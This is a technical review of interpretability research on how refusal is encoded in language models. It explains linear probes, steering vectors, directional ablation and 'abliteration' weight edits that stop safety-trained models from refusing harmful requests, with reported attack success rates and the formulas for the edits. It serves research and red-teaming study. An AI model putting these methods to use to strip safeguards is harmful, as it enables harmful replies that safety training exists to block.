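# Moving a language model's internal state from refusal to acceptance: probes, steering vectors and attention heads compared

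## How refusal shows up inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it further to make it a chat assistant, and part of this training, called safety training or alignment, makes it refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. The numbers the model computes while producing a reply differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Some researchers try to turn refusals into answers by shifting those numbers.

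Some researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell refused requests from answered ones using the numbers that make up a model's internal state. Others compute a steering vector, a direction along which the internal states for the two kinds of request differ, or search for the attention heads (small units inside each layer) that contribute most to refusing. All of these methods depend on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, carries information from a request to a reply.

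### From the request to the first word of the reply

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a plan to hack into a government database and steal sensitive information. The software around the model first wraps the request in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The model then replaces every token with a vector, a list of numbers.

This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

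Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Its attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the streams of later ones, so that the vector for "database" can come to reflect that the word "hack" stood before it. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps as

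$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and MLP is the feed-forward block. Such a vector is called an activation.

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a head can draw only on token $i$ and the tokens before it. The last token of the prompt belongs to the template and comes after everything the user wrote, so it can draw on all of it. After the final layer, the model converts that token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the first word of the reply. For the hacking request, a safety-trained model will probably favour "I", the start of "I cannot help with that".

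Because layers only add to the stream, researchers can add a vector too, and later layers will process it along with the rest. For the same reason, they can split an activation into the contributions of single heads. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Activations in large models are also sums, but it takes experiments to find out what a given head does there.

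### What safety training changes

Safety training typically combines supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate replies written by people, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies that people prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly affects the first few tokens of the reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable".

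Qi and colleagues then took the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, and supplied the opening words of a refusal. Starting replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Ordinary text already contains many refusals that continue as refusals, so training can make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few stock openings. A token-by-token comparison of the trained and base models supports this, since their predictions differed far more at the start of a harmful answer than later in it. The resulting protection is weak, and forcing trained models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

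These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern persists. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that the large majority of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B start with "I" (or, for one of the models, "As"), while almost no compliant answers do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the concentration of refusal in the first tokens as an established property of current models.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, fit the account less well. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful requests from two such models and found that the vast majority began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. The first word therefore poorly predicts whether these models will refuse, but changing it still affects the reply. When the researchers forced replies to begin with a single safety-related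 word, harmful replies fell from about 37% to about 4% in one model and from about 49% to 20% in the other.

If training mostly changes how replies begin, the knowledge behind a harmful answer should still be in the weights, and several results suggest that it is. *Who's asking?* (2024) generated text directly from a model's earlier layers and had three people rate each response. The early layers produced harmful content more often than the full model did, but also more completely uninformative text. In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that had supposedly unlearned harmful knowledge and report succeeding on 97.34% of requests. They conclude that the unlearning may not have worked.

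Language models also seem to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at least partly before safety training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and found that the probes separated unsafe from safe prompts better than a classifier that saw only the words. According to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), the early layers already mark an input as harmful, and alignment makes the middle layers link that mark to the negative tone of a refusal, a step that unaligned base models lack. Xu and colleagues, however, found the two kinds of request much harder to separate in Alpaca, a model without safety alignment, than in two aligned models. Safety training may sharpen a distinction that pretraining leaves blurred, probably more in some models than in others.

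### Contrastive prompts and the two regions

To see the distinction, researchers give a model contrastive prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and compare the activations layer by layer, usually at the last token. The sets can be small. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind to compute their vectors and 32 of each to choose among them. They took the harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) matched their prompts more closely. They paired the database request with a harmless request for a strategy for *securing* the database and *protecting* the information, so differences in topic or sentence structure cannot explain the difference in activations.

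The activations for harmful and benign prompts form separate clusters when plotted in two dimensions. Winninger and colleagues saw this separation about a third of the way through a small Llama model. In the aligned models that Xu and colleagues tested, a linear classifier told the two sets apart with over 95% accuracy well before the halfway point and over 98% in the last layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) follows individual prompts through the layers by measuring how closely the last token's activation aligns with a learned "harm" direction. The alignment for harmful prompts is near zero in the early layers, rises steadily through the middle layers and stays strongly positive to the end, while for benign prompts it stays near zero throughout. This pattern held in four model families.

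It makes sense that the clusters form in the middle layers, because whether a request is harmful depends on a combination of words, and attention heads need several layers to bring those words together at the last token. Separation in the very first layers is more suspect. Winninger and colleagues report probe accuracy above 95% within the first few layers, but their paired prompts differ in the very words that reveal the label, so a classifier might need little more than the difference between "hacking" and "securing".

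The clusters mix two things that usually go together, how harmful a request is and whether the model will refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them using a model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the answered harmful requests still clustered with the other harmful ones. At the last token of the template, a few positions later, they clustered with the answered requests, and the wrongly refused harmless requests clustered with the refused ones. The template tokens also contribute to refusal. Without them, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B on harmful requests dropped from 96% to 58.9%, with smaller drops in two other models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds a much clearer safety signal at the tokens that open the assistant's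 turn than at the last word of generated text.

The refusal region is the part of activation space that refused requests occupy, and the acceptance region is the part that answered requests occupy. To draw a line between them a researcher needs a rule. Zhao and colleagues use the cluster centres. For an activation $h$ they compute

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted}})$$

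where $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ is the average activation of refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{accepted}}$ is the average for accepted harmless ones, and the cosine measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. A positive score puts $h$ in the refusal region. Winninger and colleagues use the boundary of a probe or, alternatively, the sign of the activation's component along a refusal direction. These rules will not always agree on a borderline request, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the clusters are probably fuzzy and overlapping, so that zero may not be the best cut-off.

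Both regions are a researcher's description of the data. Nothing in the weights is labelled "refusal", and a different set of prompts gives a somewhat different boundary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts had largely learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and that simple word-pattern methods did about as well. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. Even a direction that reliably changes behaviour has no settled meaning. Arditi and colleagues note that theirs might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name.

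How refusal appears inside a model also varies with the model and with when it is measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is spread out and that no single direction controls it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, the internal states for harmful and benign prompts overlap before the reasoning starts and separate clearly only just before the final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report that refusal in such a model depends on the written chain of thought as well as on the activations.

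### Two ways to move a request

Someone who wants the model to answer a request in the refusal region can move its activations in either of two ways.

One way to move a model from refusal to acceptance is to change its activations while it runs, leaving the user's text unchanged. Code interrupts the computation at some layer, adds a vector to the residual stream or removes part of the stream, and then runs the remaining layers. The method is direct, but it requires control of the machine running the model. It can also produce activations that no real text would produce, and Winninger and colleagues object that these may provide little information about the model's normal behaviour.

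The other is to change the prompt. Attention heads copy information from the added words to the last token, which shifts its activation. Developers do this routinely when they put a safety instruction in front of the user's request. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that such instructions push both harmful and harmless requests in a direction of higher refusal, without making the two kinds easier to tell apart. An attacker wants the opposite shift. Finding a prompt that produces it is harder than adding a vector, because the attacker can only choose among the tokens in the vocabulary, and there may be many activations that no prompt can produce. But the result is ordinary text, which Xu and colleagues point out may also work on models that are reachable only through a company's interface.

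*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the usual baseline for prompt attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix that makes the reply likely to open with an affirmative phrase. Its objective takes no account of the model's internal structure. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) extends and re-tests the method.

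An adversarial suffix can work by changing the model's activations even if it wasn't designed to. Arditi and colleagues compared one adversarial suffix for a small Qwen model with random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the last token's activation strongly aligned with the refusal direction, while the adversarial one reduced that alignment to near the level of harmless requests. This result covers only one suffix on one model, but it suggests why researchers began to target activations deliberately.

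The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, often another language model, counts the reply as harmful compliance. It depends a good deal on the judge. White-box access means that the attacker can read the model's weights, gradients and activations, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. All three families of attack need this access to locate what they target. Winninger and colleagues built a prompt-based version of each, so all three can move a request either by changing the prompt or by changing the model's internal state directly.

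| Family | What it locates | What it changes while the model runs | What it changes through the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | A boundary between the refusal and acceptance regions | Pushes activations across the boundary | Adds text that brings the activation to the acceptance side |
| Steering vectors | A direction along which refused and answered requests differ | Adds or subtracts the vector, or removes the component along it | Adds text that lowers the component along the direction |
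| Attention heads | The heads whose output affects refusal | Switches those heads off or weakens them | Adds text that draws the heads' attention away from the harmful words |

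## Linear probes that separate refused from answered requests

A linear probe reduces an activation to a single score. It multiplies every number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant $b$, the bias. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}(h)}}$$

The weights form a vector $w$ of the same length as $h$. In this report, a positive score means refusal, although papers differ in which side they count as positive. To train a probe, a researcher runs contrastive prompts through the model, records each prompt's activations at one layer and labels them. An algorithm then adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model, until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

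For an activation $h = (3, 4)$, a probe with $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = -1$ gives a score of $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 - 1 = 3.8$. The sigmoid converts this score to a refusal probability of about 0.98. Real activations have far more than two entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

The boundary between the two regions lies where the score is zero and the probability is one half. With two entries it is a straight line, and with thousands it is the flat equivalent, a hyperplane. The vector $w$ stands at right angles to it. Adding a shift $\delta$ to the activation changes the score by

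$$w \cdot \delta = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the shift and $w$. For a shift of a given length, the score falls fastest when $\cos\theta = -1$, that is, when the shift points directly against $w$. In the example $w$ has length 1, so the activation lies exactly 3.8 units from the boundary, and this distance is its margin. A shift that changed only the first entry would need a length of 4.75 to reach the boundary, and one that changed only the second would need 6.33. For an attacker the shortest route matters because large shifts tend to make the model's text repetitive or incoherent.

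### Accuracy from layer to layer

Winninger and colleagues trained one probe for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. Accuracy was 79.4% at layer 1, 86.3% at layer 2 and 95.1% at layer 3, and from layer 5 on it stayed between 97% and 100%. In the last third of this model and three other small ones, a probe trained on one layer also worked well on the activations of neighbouring layers, so the boundary seems to change little between layers there.

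These accuracies are probably too high. The researchers trained the probes on 60 harmful prompts and 60 harmless counterparts, and they mention no separate test prompts when describing the probes. They also tried several training settings at each layer. An activation in this model has 2,048 entries, and with so many dimensions some hyperplane will separate almost any 120 points, however they are labeled. A high score on the training prompts would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

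Xu and colleagues trained probes on 140 harmful and 140 harmless instructions, then measured their accuracy on test prompts. In two chat models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, accuracy passed 95% at the 10th or 11th layer, about a third of the way through. They also trained probes on a single pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, five times. The accuracy of these probes ranged from 61% to 87% at layer 10 and from 92% to 98% at layer 15. One pair can be enough because the two groups lie so far apart that even a badly placed boundary will put most prompts on the correct side. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the median distance between a harmful and a harmless instruction was 114, compared with 58 between two harmful ones and 84 between two harmless ones.

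In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) drew 100 pairs of prompts at random, trained a probe on half and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Test accuracy varied between draws, most of all in the early layers, so whether a layer counts as separable can depend on which prompts a researcher picked.

### From classifier to attack

Xu and colleagues use the probe to change activations. They call $w$ a safety concept activation vector, after an older technique for linking a network's activations to concepts that people recognise. While the model runs, their code computes the probe's score at each layer where the probe is accurate. If the activation lies on the refusal side, the code pushes it against $w$ until the probe gives the request a very low probability of being malicious. The push is larger for activations farther inside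 the refusal region.

Tests of the method used 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 judged 92% of the AdvBench replies and 96% of the StrongREJECT replies useful to someone with the harmful goal. It found language flaws in 2% and 10% of the replies, respectively, compared with 24% to 70% for two rival methods that also change activations. This fits the argument for changing activations as little as possible. Across seven open-weight models, the average share of useful replies was 84% on AdvBench and 90% on StrongREJECT. The often-quoted average of 99% comes from a looser measure that counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The same probe can also guide a search for text to add to the prompt, though with less success on Llama-2.

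Chen and colleagues got very different results when they ran this method. Its average harmfulness score was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 across seven general-purpose models, and close to zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attribute this to oversteering: activations grow by orders of magnitude from the first layers to the last, so a method that targets the same probe score at every layer pushes the small activations much too hard. They had also corrected an indexing error in the original code and trained the probes on different prompts, and either change could account for part of the gap.

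Their own method adapts the push to the typical size of the activations at each layer and improves the push's direction over repeated rounds. In each round, they run harmful prompts through the model while steering it with the current probe, and a separate judge model decides which replies comply. They then train a new probe on the activations behind those replies, using the judge's verdicts as labels. On 200 requests from the StrongREJECT and HarmBench benchmarks, the average score was 0.80 for the seven general-purpose models and 0.70 for 12 models specially trained against jailbreaks. The earlier method scored 0.05 on those 12 models. One of the three judges that scored these replies had also supplied the training labels, but the other two gave scores that were just as high or higher on most models.

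Li, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *CAVGAN*, replaced the fixed probe with two small networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the activations of harmless requests from those of harmful ones, and the generator learns to shift the harmful ones so that the discriminator mistakes them for harmless. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 88.85% on three models and also use the discriminator as a defence. But in their own comparison, the simpler method of Xu and colleagues did better on most measures for two of the three models, so the added complexity doesn't clearly help.

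| Who ran the test | Models | Measure | Xu and colleagues' method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7 open-weight chat models | Useful replies, AdvBench | 84% on average | not applicable |
| Li and colleagues | 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Useful replies, AdvBench | 81% to 98% | 87% to 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 general-purpose models | Average harmfulness, 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
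| Chen and colleagues | 12 models hardened against jailbreaks | Average harmfulness, 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Harmfulness scores and success rates are different measures, but that alone is unlikely to explain why one method looks near-perfect in two papers and weak in a third. Li and colleagues' rerun suggests that the original result was not due to chance, but that result seems to depend heavily on the implementation and on the size of the target model's activations.

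### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about a request, but not that later layers use this information in determining whether the model refuses. The question of what probes show is older than work on refusal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to recognise true statements, and how Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on simple negations. The probes had apparently detected something that was correlated with truth in the training data.

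Xu and colleagues have some evidence that refusal depends on what their probes read. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat at one layer at a time. Pushes at three layers where the classes were separable made the model comply more often, while a push at the very start of the model, before the classes separate, did not. When they pushed at a single middle layer, the probes at later layers gradually moved back towards "malicious", which suggests that those layers draw on other information still present in the activation. (The same redundancy limits attacks that delete a single direction.)

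Another of their comparisons supports their case less than they think. They list the average malicious probability after five different attacks next to the success rates and conclude that lower probabilities go with more success. This is broadly true, but one rival method lowered the probability to 0.04% on AdvBench and got answers to 76% of requests, while another left it at 10% and got answers to 90%. An activation that the probe classifies as harmless with high confidence doesn't necessarily make the model more willing to answer.

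Other experiments have compared equally accurate probes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a refusal probe trained on activations before a normalisation step was as accurate as one trained after it, but pushing along its direction had half the effect on behaviour. Xu and colleagues found that changing a penalty term in the probe's training took their success rate, by the looser measure, from 100% to 0%. Many hyperplanes can separate two distant clusters about equally well while pointing in quite different directions. Accuracy depends only on which side of the hyperplane each prompt falls, so equally accurate probes can differ in how well their directions steer the model.

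*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to analyze a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the ones the model used. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The figures may differ for a refusal probe, but its weights could easily contain a similar mixture of features the model uses and features that matter only to the probe.

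Weak probes are even riskier to rely on. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. One direction predicted this behaviour with a score of 0.632, which was statistically significantly better than chance, yet removing it changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general threshold score. Refusal probes usually score far higher, so this problem probably affects them less.

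The best check on a probe is to intervene in the model and watch its replies, and some researchers now refuse to draw conclusions without doing so. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests in encoded form, withdrew a claim about model internals because its probe evidence was only correlational. Chen and colleagues tested whether pushing harder along a probe's direction kept producing more harmful replies. With the original probes it did not, and in 10 of the 12 hardened models the weakest of four pushes worked best. With probes retrained on the judge's labels, most models reached their highest scores at one of the two strongest pushes. The new direction tracks compliance more closely, but it still doesn't show which parts of the model produce the refusal.

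### Bias from the training prompts

A probe can learn any difference between its two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to refusal. Winninger and colleagues drew the harmful half of their 60 pairs from AdvBench. They found that 46% of the benchmark concerns cybersecurity and that many of its requests are reworded versions of one another. This bias showed in their attacks, where requests about bombs often led the models to talk about bombs and then write Python classes named "Bomb" or "Explosion". The attack had moved the request to the acceptance side by turning it into a programming exercise, and a judge that looked only for refusals would have counted it as a success.

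Winninger's follow-up post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports that probes trained on the same data from different random starting points settled on different directions. He attributes this to the small, mostly cybersecurity-related dataset, and suggests that the probes overfitted or got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Overfitting is more likely, because a one-layer probe with the standard loss function has no local minimum worse than the best solution. But 120 prompts leave thousands of dimensions almost unconstrained, so the final weights there may largely reflect their starting values.

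More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless prompts always differ in several ways at once, so a probe trained on a pair about baking a cake and building a bomb could learn to detect refusal, ethics or just the topic. When they trained on 871 harmful and 871 harmless prompts instead of 50 of each, the average score on the hardened models rose only from 0.44 to 0.46. Their retraining cycle raised it to 0.70 with fewer activations because it compares refusals and answers to the same harmful prompts, which prevents the probe from using the topic to tell them apart.

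Xu et al. and Winninger et al. labelled prompts as harmful or harmless, then treated the harmful side of the boundary as the refusal region. This makes no difference for most prompts and most safety-trained models, since the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in the training set and answer the harmless ones. It matters for harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao et al. used such cases to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, and also steered models along a direction for each. Both directions could produce refusals, but steering along them had opposite effects in a task designed to separate the two, so the model must treat them differently.

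*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a linear probe only to test whether part of a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It separately measures whether that part pushes the output towards refusal, and does so more for harmful prompts. A probe trained on harmfulness labels can therefore classify a request correctly and still mispredict whether the model will refuse it. Such a probe can also miss harmful requests. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines jailbreak prompts that a probe on the final token fails to flag, and tests whether earlier tokens still contain evidence that the probe could detect.

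Labels based on the model's actual replies avoid the mismatch, but they depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues found that their judge could give a score of 0.4 to a detailed disclaimer that offered no help, and only 0.2 to the cut-off beginning of a long reply that did comply. They made the labels more reliable by discarding replies with middling scores, but this removed many of the replies they had generated.

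## Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Researchers can compute a steering vector for refusal without training a classifier. They take the activations of contrastive prompts at one layer and one token position and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The mean-difference vector $d$ runs from the centre of the harmless prompts to the centre of the harmful ones. Dividing $d$ by its length gives the unit vector $r$, the refusal direction. Averaging works because it cancels out much of the variation in topic, length and wording within each group, leaving the differences that consistently separate the groups. As with probes, these differences may include more than refusal.

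Suppose the activations average $(5, 3)$ on harmful prompts and $(1, 3)$ on harmless ones. Then $d = (4, 0)$ and $r = (1, 0)$. The activation $h = (3, 4)$ from the probe example has a component of $r \cdot h = 3$ along $r$.

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) link a model's ability to represent an abstract concept such as harm as a single direction to the number of entries in its activations. They gave models of different sizes prompts describing pleasant and unpleasant events. In the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 entries, and probes generalised clearly better above 2,000 entries than below. They tested emotion rather than safety because the smallest models had no safety-trained versions. The models also came from different families, so size may not fully explain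 the results.

### Adding a direction and removing it

The simpler intervention adds a multiple of $r$ to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 4$, which is the length of $d$, a typical harmless activation moves from $(1, 3)$ to $(5, 3)$, the centre of the harmful prompts. With $\alpha = -4$, the activation $(3, 4)$ moves to $(-1, 4)$, away from refusal.

Directional ablation removes the component along $r$, whatever its size:

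$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ this gives $(3, 4) - 3 \times (1, 0) = (0, 4)$. The second entry doesn't change, and neither would any other component at right angles to $r$.

Subtracting $d$ disrupts the model's handling of harmless prompts more than ablating it does. Subtraction moves a typical harmless activation from $(1, 3)$ to $(-3, 3)$, where the model's activations may never normally lie, while ablation moves it only to $(0, 3)$. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage using loss, which here is how badly a model predicted its own earlier replies to harmless instructions. For Llama-3 8B, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction, although both interventions cut refusals equally well. Subtraction did more damage in all 13 models they tested.

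Ablation is also flawed because it sets the component to zero even when its typical value on harmless prompts is different (here, 1). Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the refusal direction therefore contains part of the harmless average, and that some later methods correct for the offset.

Arditi and colleagues add the vector only at the layer they took it from, but ablate at every layer, after both the attention step and the feed-forward step. In both cases they change the activations of all tokens. If they ablated only once, later layers could write the component back. Winninger and colleagues saw this happen when they reversed the component's sign, which would turn $(3, 4)$ into $(-3, 4)$, at four layers of a small Llama model. The activations drifted back towards refusal between those layers.

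### Writing the change into the weights

Ablation at run time needs code that interrupts the model at every layer. The same effect can be achieved by editing the weights once. Each attention or feed-forward step ends by multiplying some internal vector $t$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result to the residual stream. The edit replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

which removes the component along $r$ from every column of the matrix. After that, the step can't add anything along $r$, whatever $t$ is.

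To see why this matches ablation at run time, suppose the stream $x$ has no component along $r$ before the step. Then $r^{\top} x = 0$, and ablating the stream after the step gives

$$(x + Wt) - r r^{\top}(x + Wt) = x + (W - r r^{\top} W)\,t = x + W't$$

The right-hand side is what the edited model computes without ablation. The matrices that produce each token's starting vector are edited in the same way, so the stream starts with no component along $r$, and no later step adds one. In the running example, if the stream is $(0, 4)$ and a step would add $(2, 5)$, ablation at run time turns the sum $(2, 9)$ into $(0, 9)$. The edited step adds $(0, 5)$ instead, which also gives $(0, 9)$.

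An edited model runs on ordinary software, and anyone can share it like any other set of weights. The technique is commonly called abliteration, and Young notes that many models modified this way are available online. The proof assumes that each matrix writes directly to the residual stream, but some newer designs rescale the output first. Young observes that part of the removed direction can then get back into the stream.

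### The experiment on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested both interventions on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, they computed a candidate mean-difference vector at every layer and every template token after the user's instruction. They tested each candidate on a small set of separate prompts, measuring how far ablating it reduced refusals of harmful requests, whether adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, and how much ablating it changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

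To avoid generating thousands of replies, the researchers estimated refusal from the probability that a reply would begin with a typical refusal token, such as "I". They chose the candidate vector whose ablation reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusals and ablating it barely affected harmless prompts. They also excluded vectors from the last fifth of the layers, because those might work just by blocking particular words, and they wanted one that acted at a higher level.

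The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose ten categories include malware, fraud and disinformation. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of these requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies across the models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe dropped from 97% to 15%.

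The gap between 1% and 15% reflects replies that neither refuse nor cause harm. For example, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. An edited Qwen 72B opened one reply with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer.

For the reverse test, the researchers added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, and it described a request for a list of verbs as "illegal and unethical".

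The edited models kept most of their general abilities. Across five standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The table shows scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, which lost the most in mathematics.

| Model | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
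|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

TruthfulQA is the exception, with scores falling by 1.0 to 5.9 points across all 13 models. Its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version offered possible motives for a cover-up. The removed direction probably helps models dispute false premises as well as refuse requests.

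### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because models largely stop refusing harmful requests when the component along it is removed. They call it sufficient because adding the vector makes models refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Both results come from interventions, so they are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.

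The researchers selected each vector because it had passed small versions of both tests. Its success on new prompts shows that such a direction exists and generalises, but doesn't rule out that other candidates would have done about as well. The researchers present the work as an existence proof and say that their way of finding the direction is probably not the best.

How necessary the direction is for refusal also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In a further test on 159 requests from HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. For the edited 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than the removed component must have stopped these models from complying.

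The wording of the system prompt isn't enough to explain this, because giving Llama's prompt to an edited Qwen 7B lowered its compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

Showing that a vector is sufficient to cause refusal doesn't show how the model normally refuses, because adding a large vector to every token can cause a refusal through a different process. Ablation can't show where in the model refusal arises, because it acts at every layer.

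### What the direction seems to encode

Researchers can interpret a direction by treating it as the model's final activation and seeing which words it would make most likely, a technique called the logit lens. When Winninger and colleagues applied it to the refusal directions from the last third of a small Llama model's layers, the top words included "cannot", "neither", "never", "illegal" and "refused". In the last two layers the top word was "I", which is how this model usually starts its refusals.

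But the direction does more than promote those words. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a refusal sentence, it did so word for word. The edited model could still write refusals but was much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Winninger and colleagues also searched for words that would bring a prompt's activation closer to the refusal direction. Starting from "How to create a", they found words such as "malicious", "scam" and "malware", and in another run they found slurs. So the direction is linked to harmful words in the prompt as well as to refusal words in the reply.

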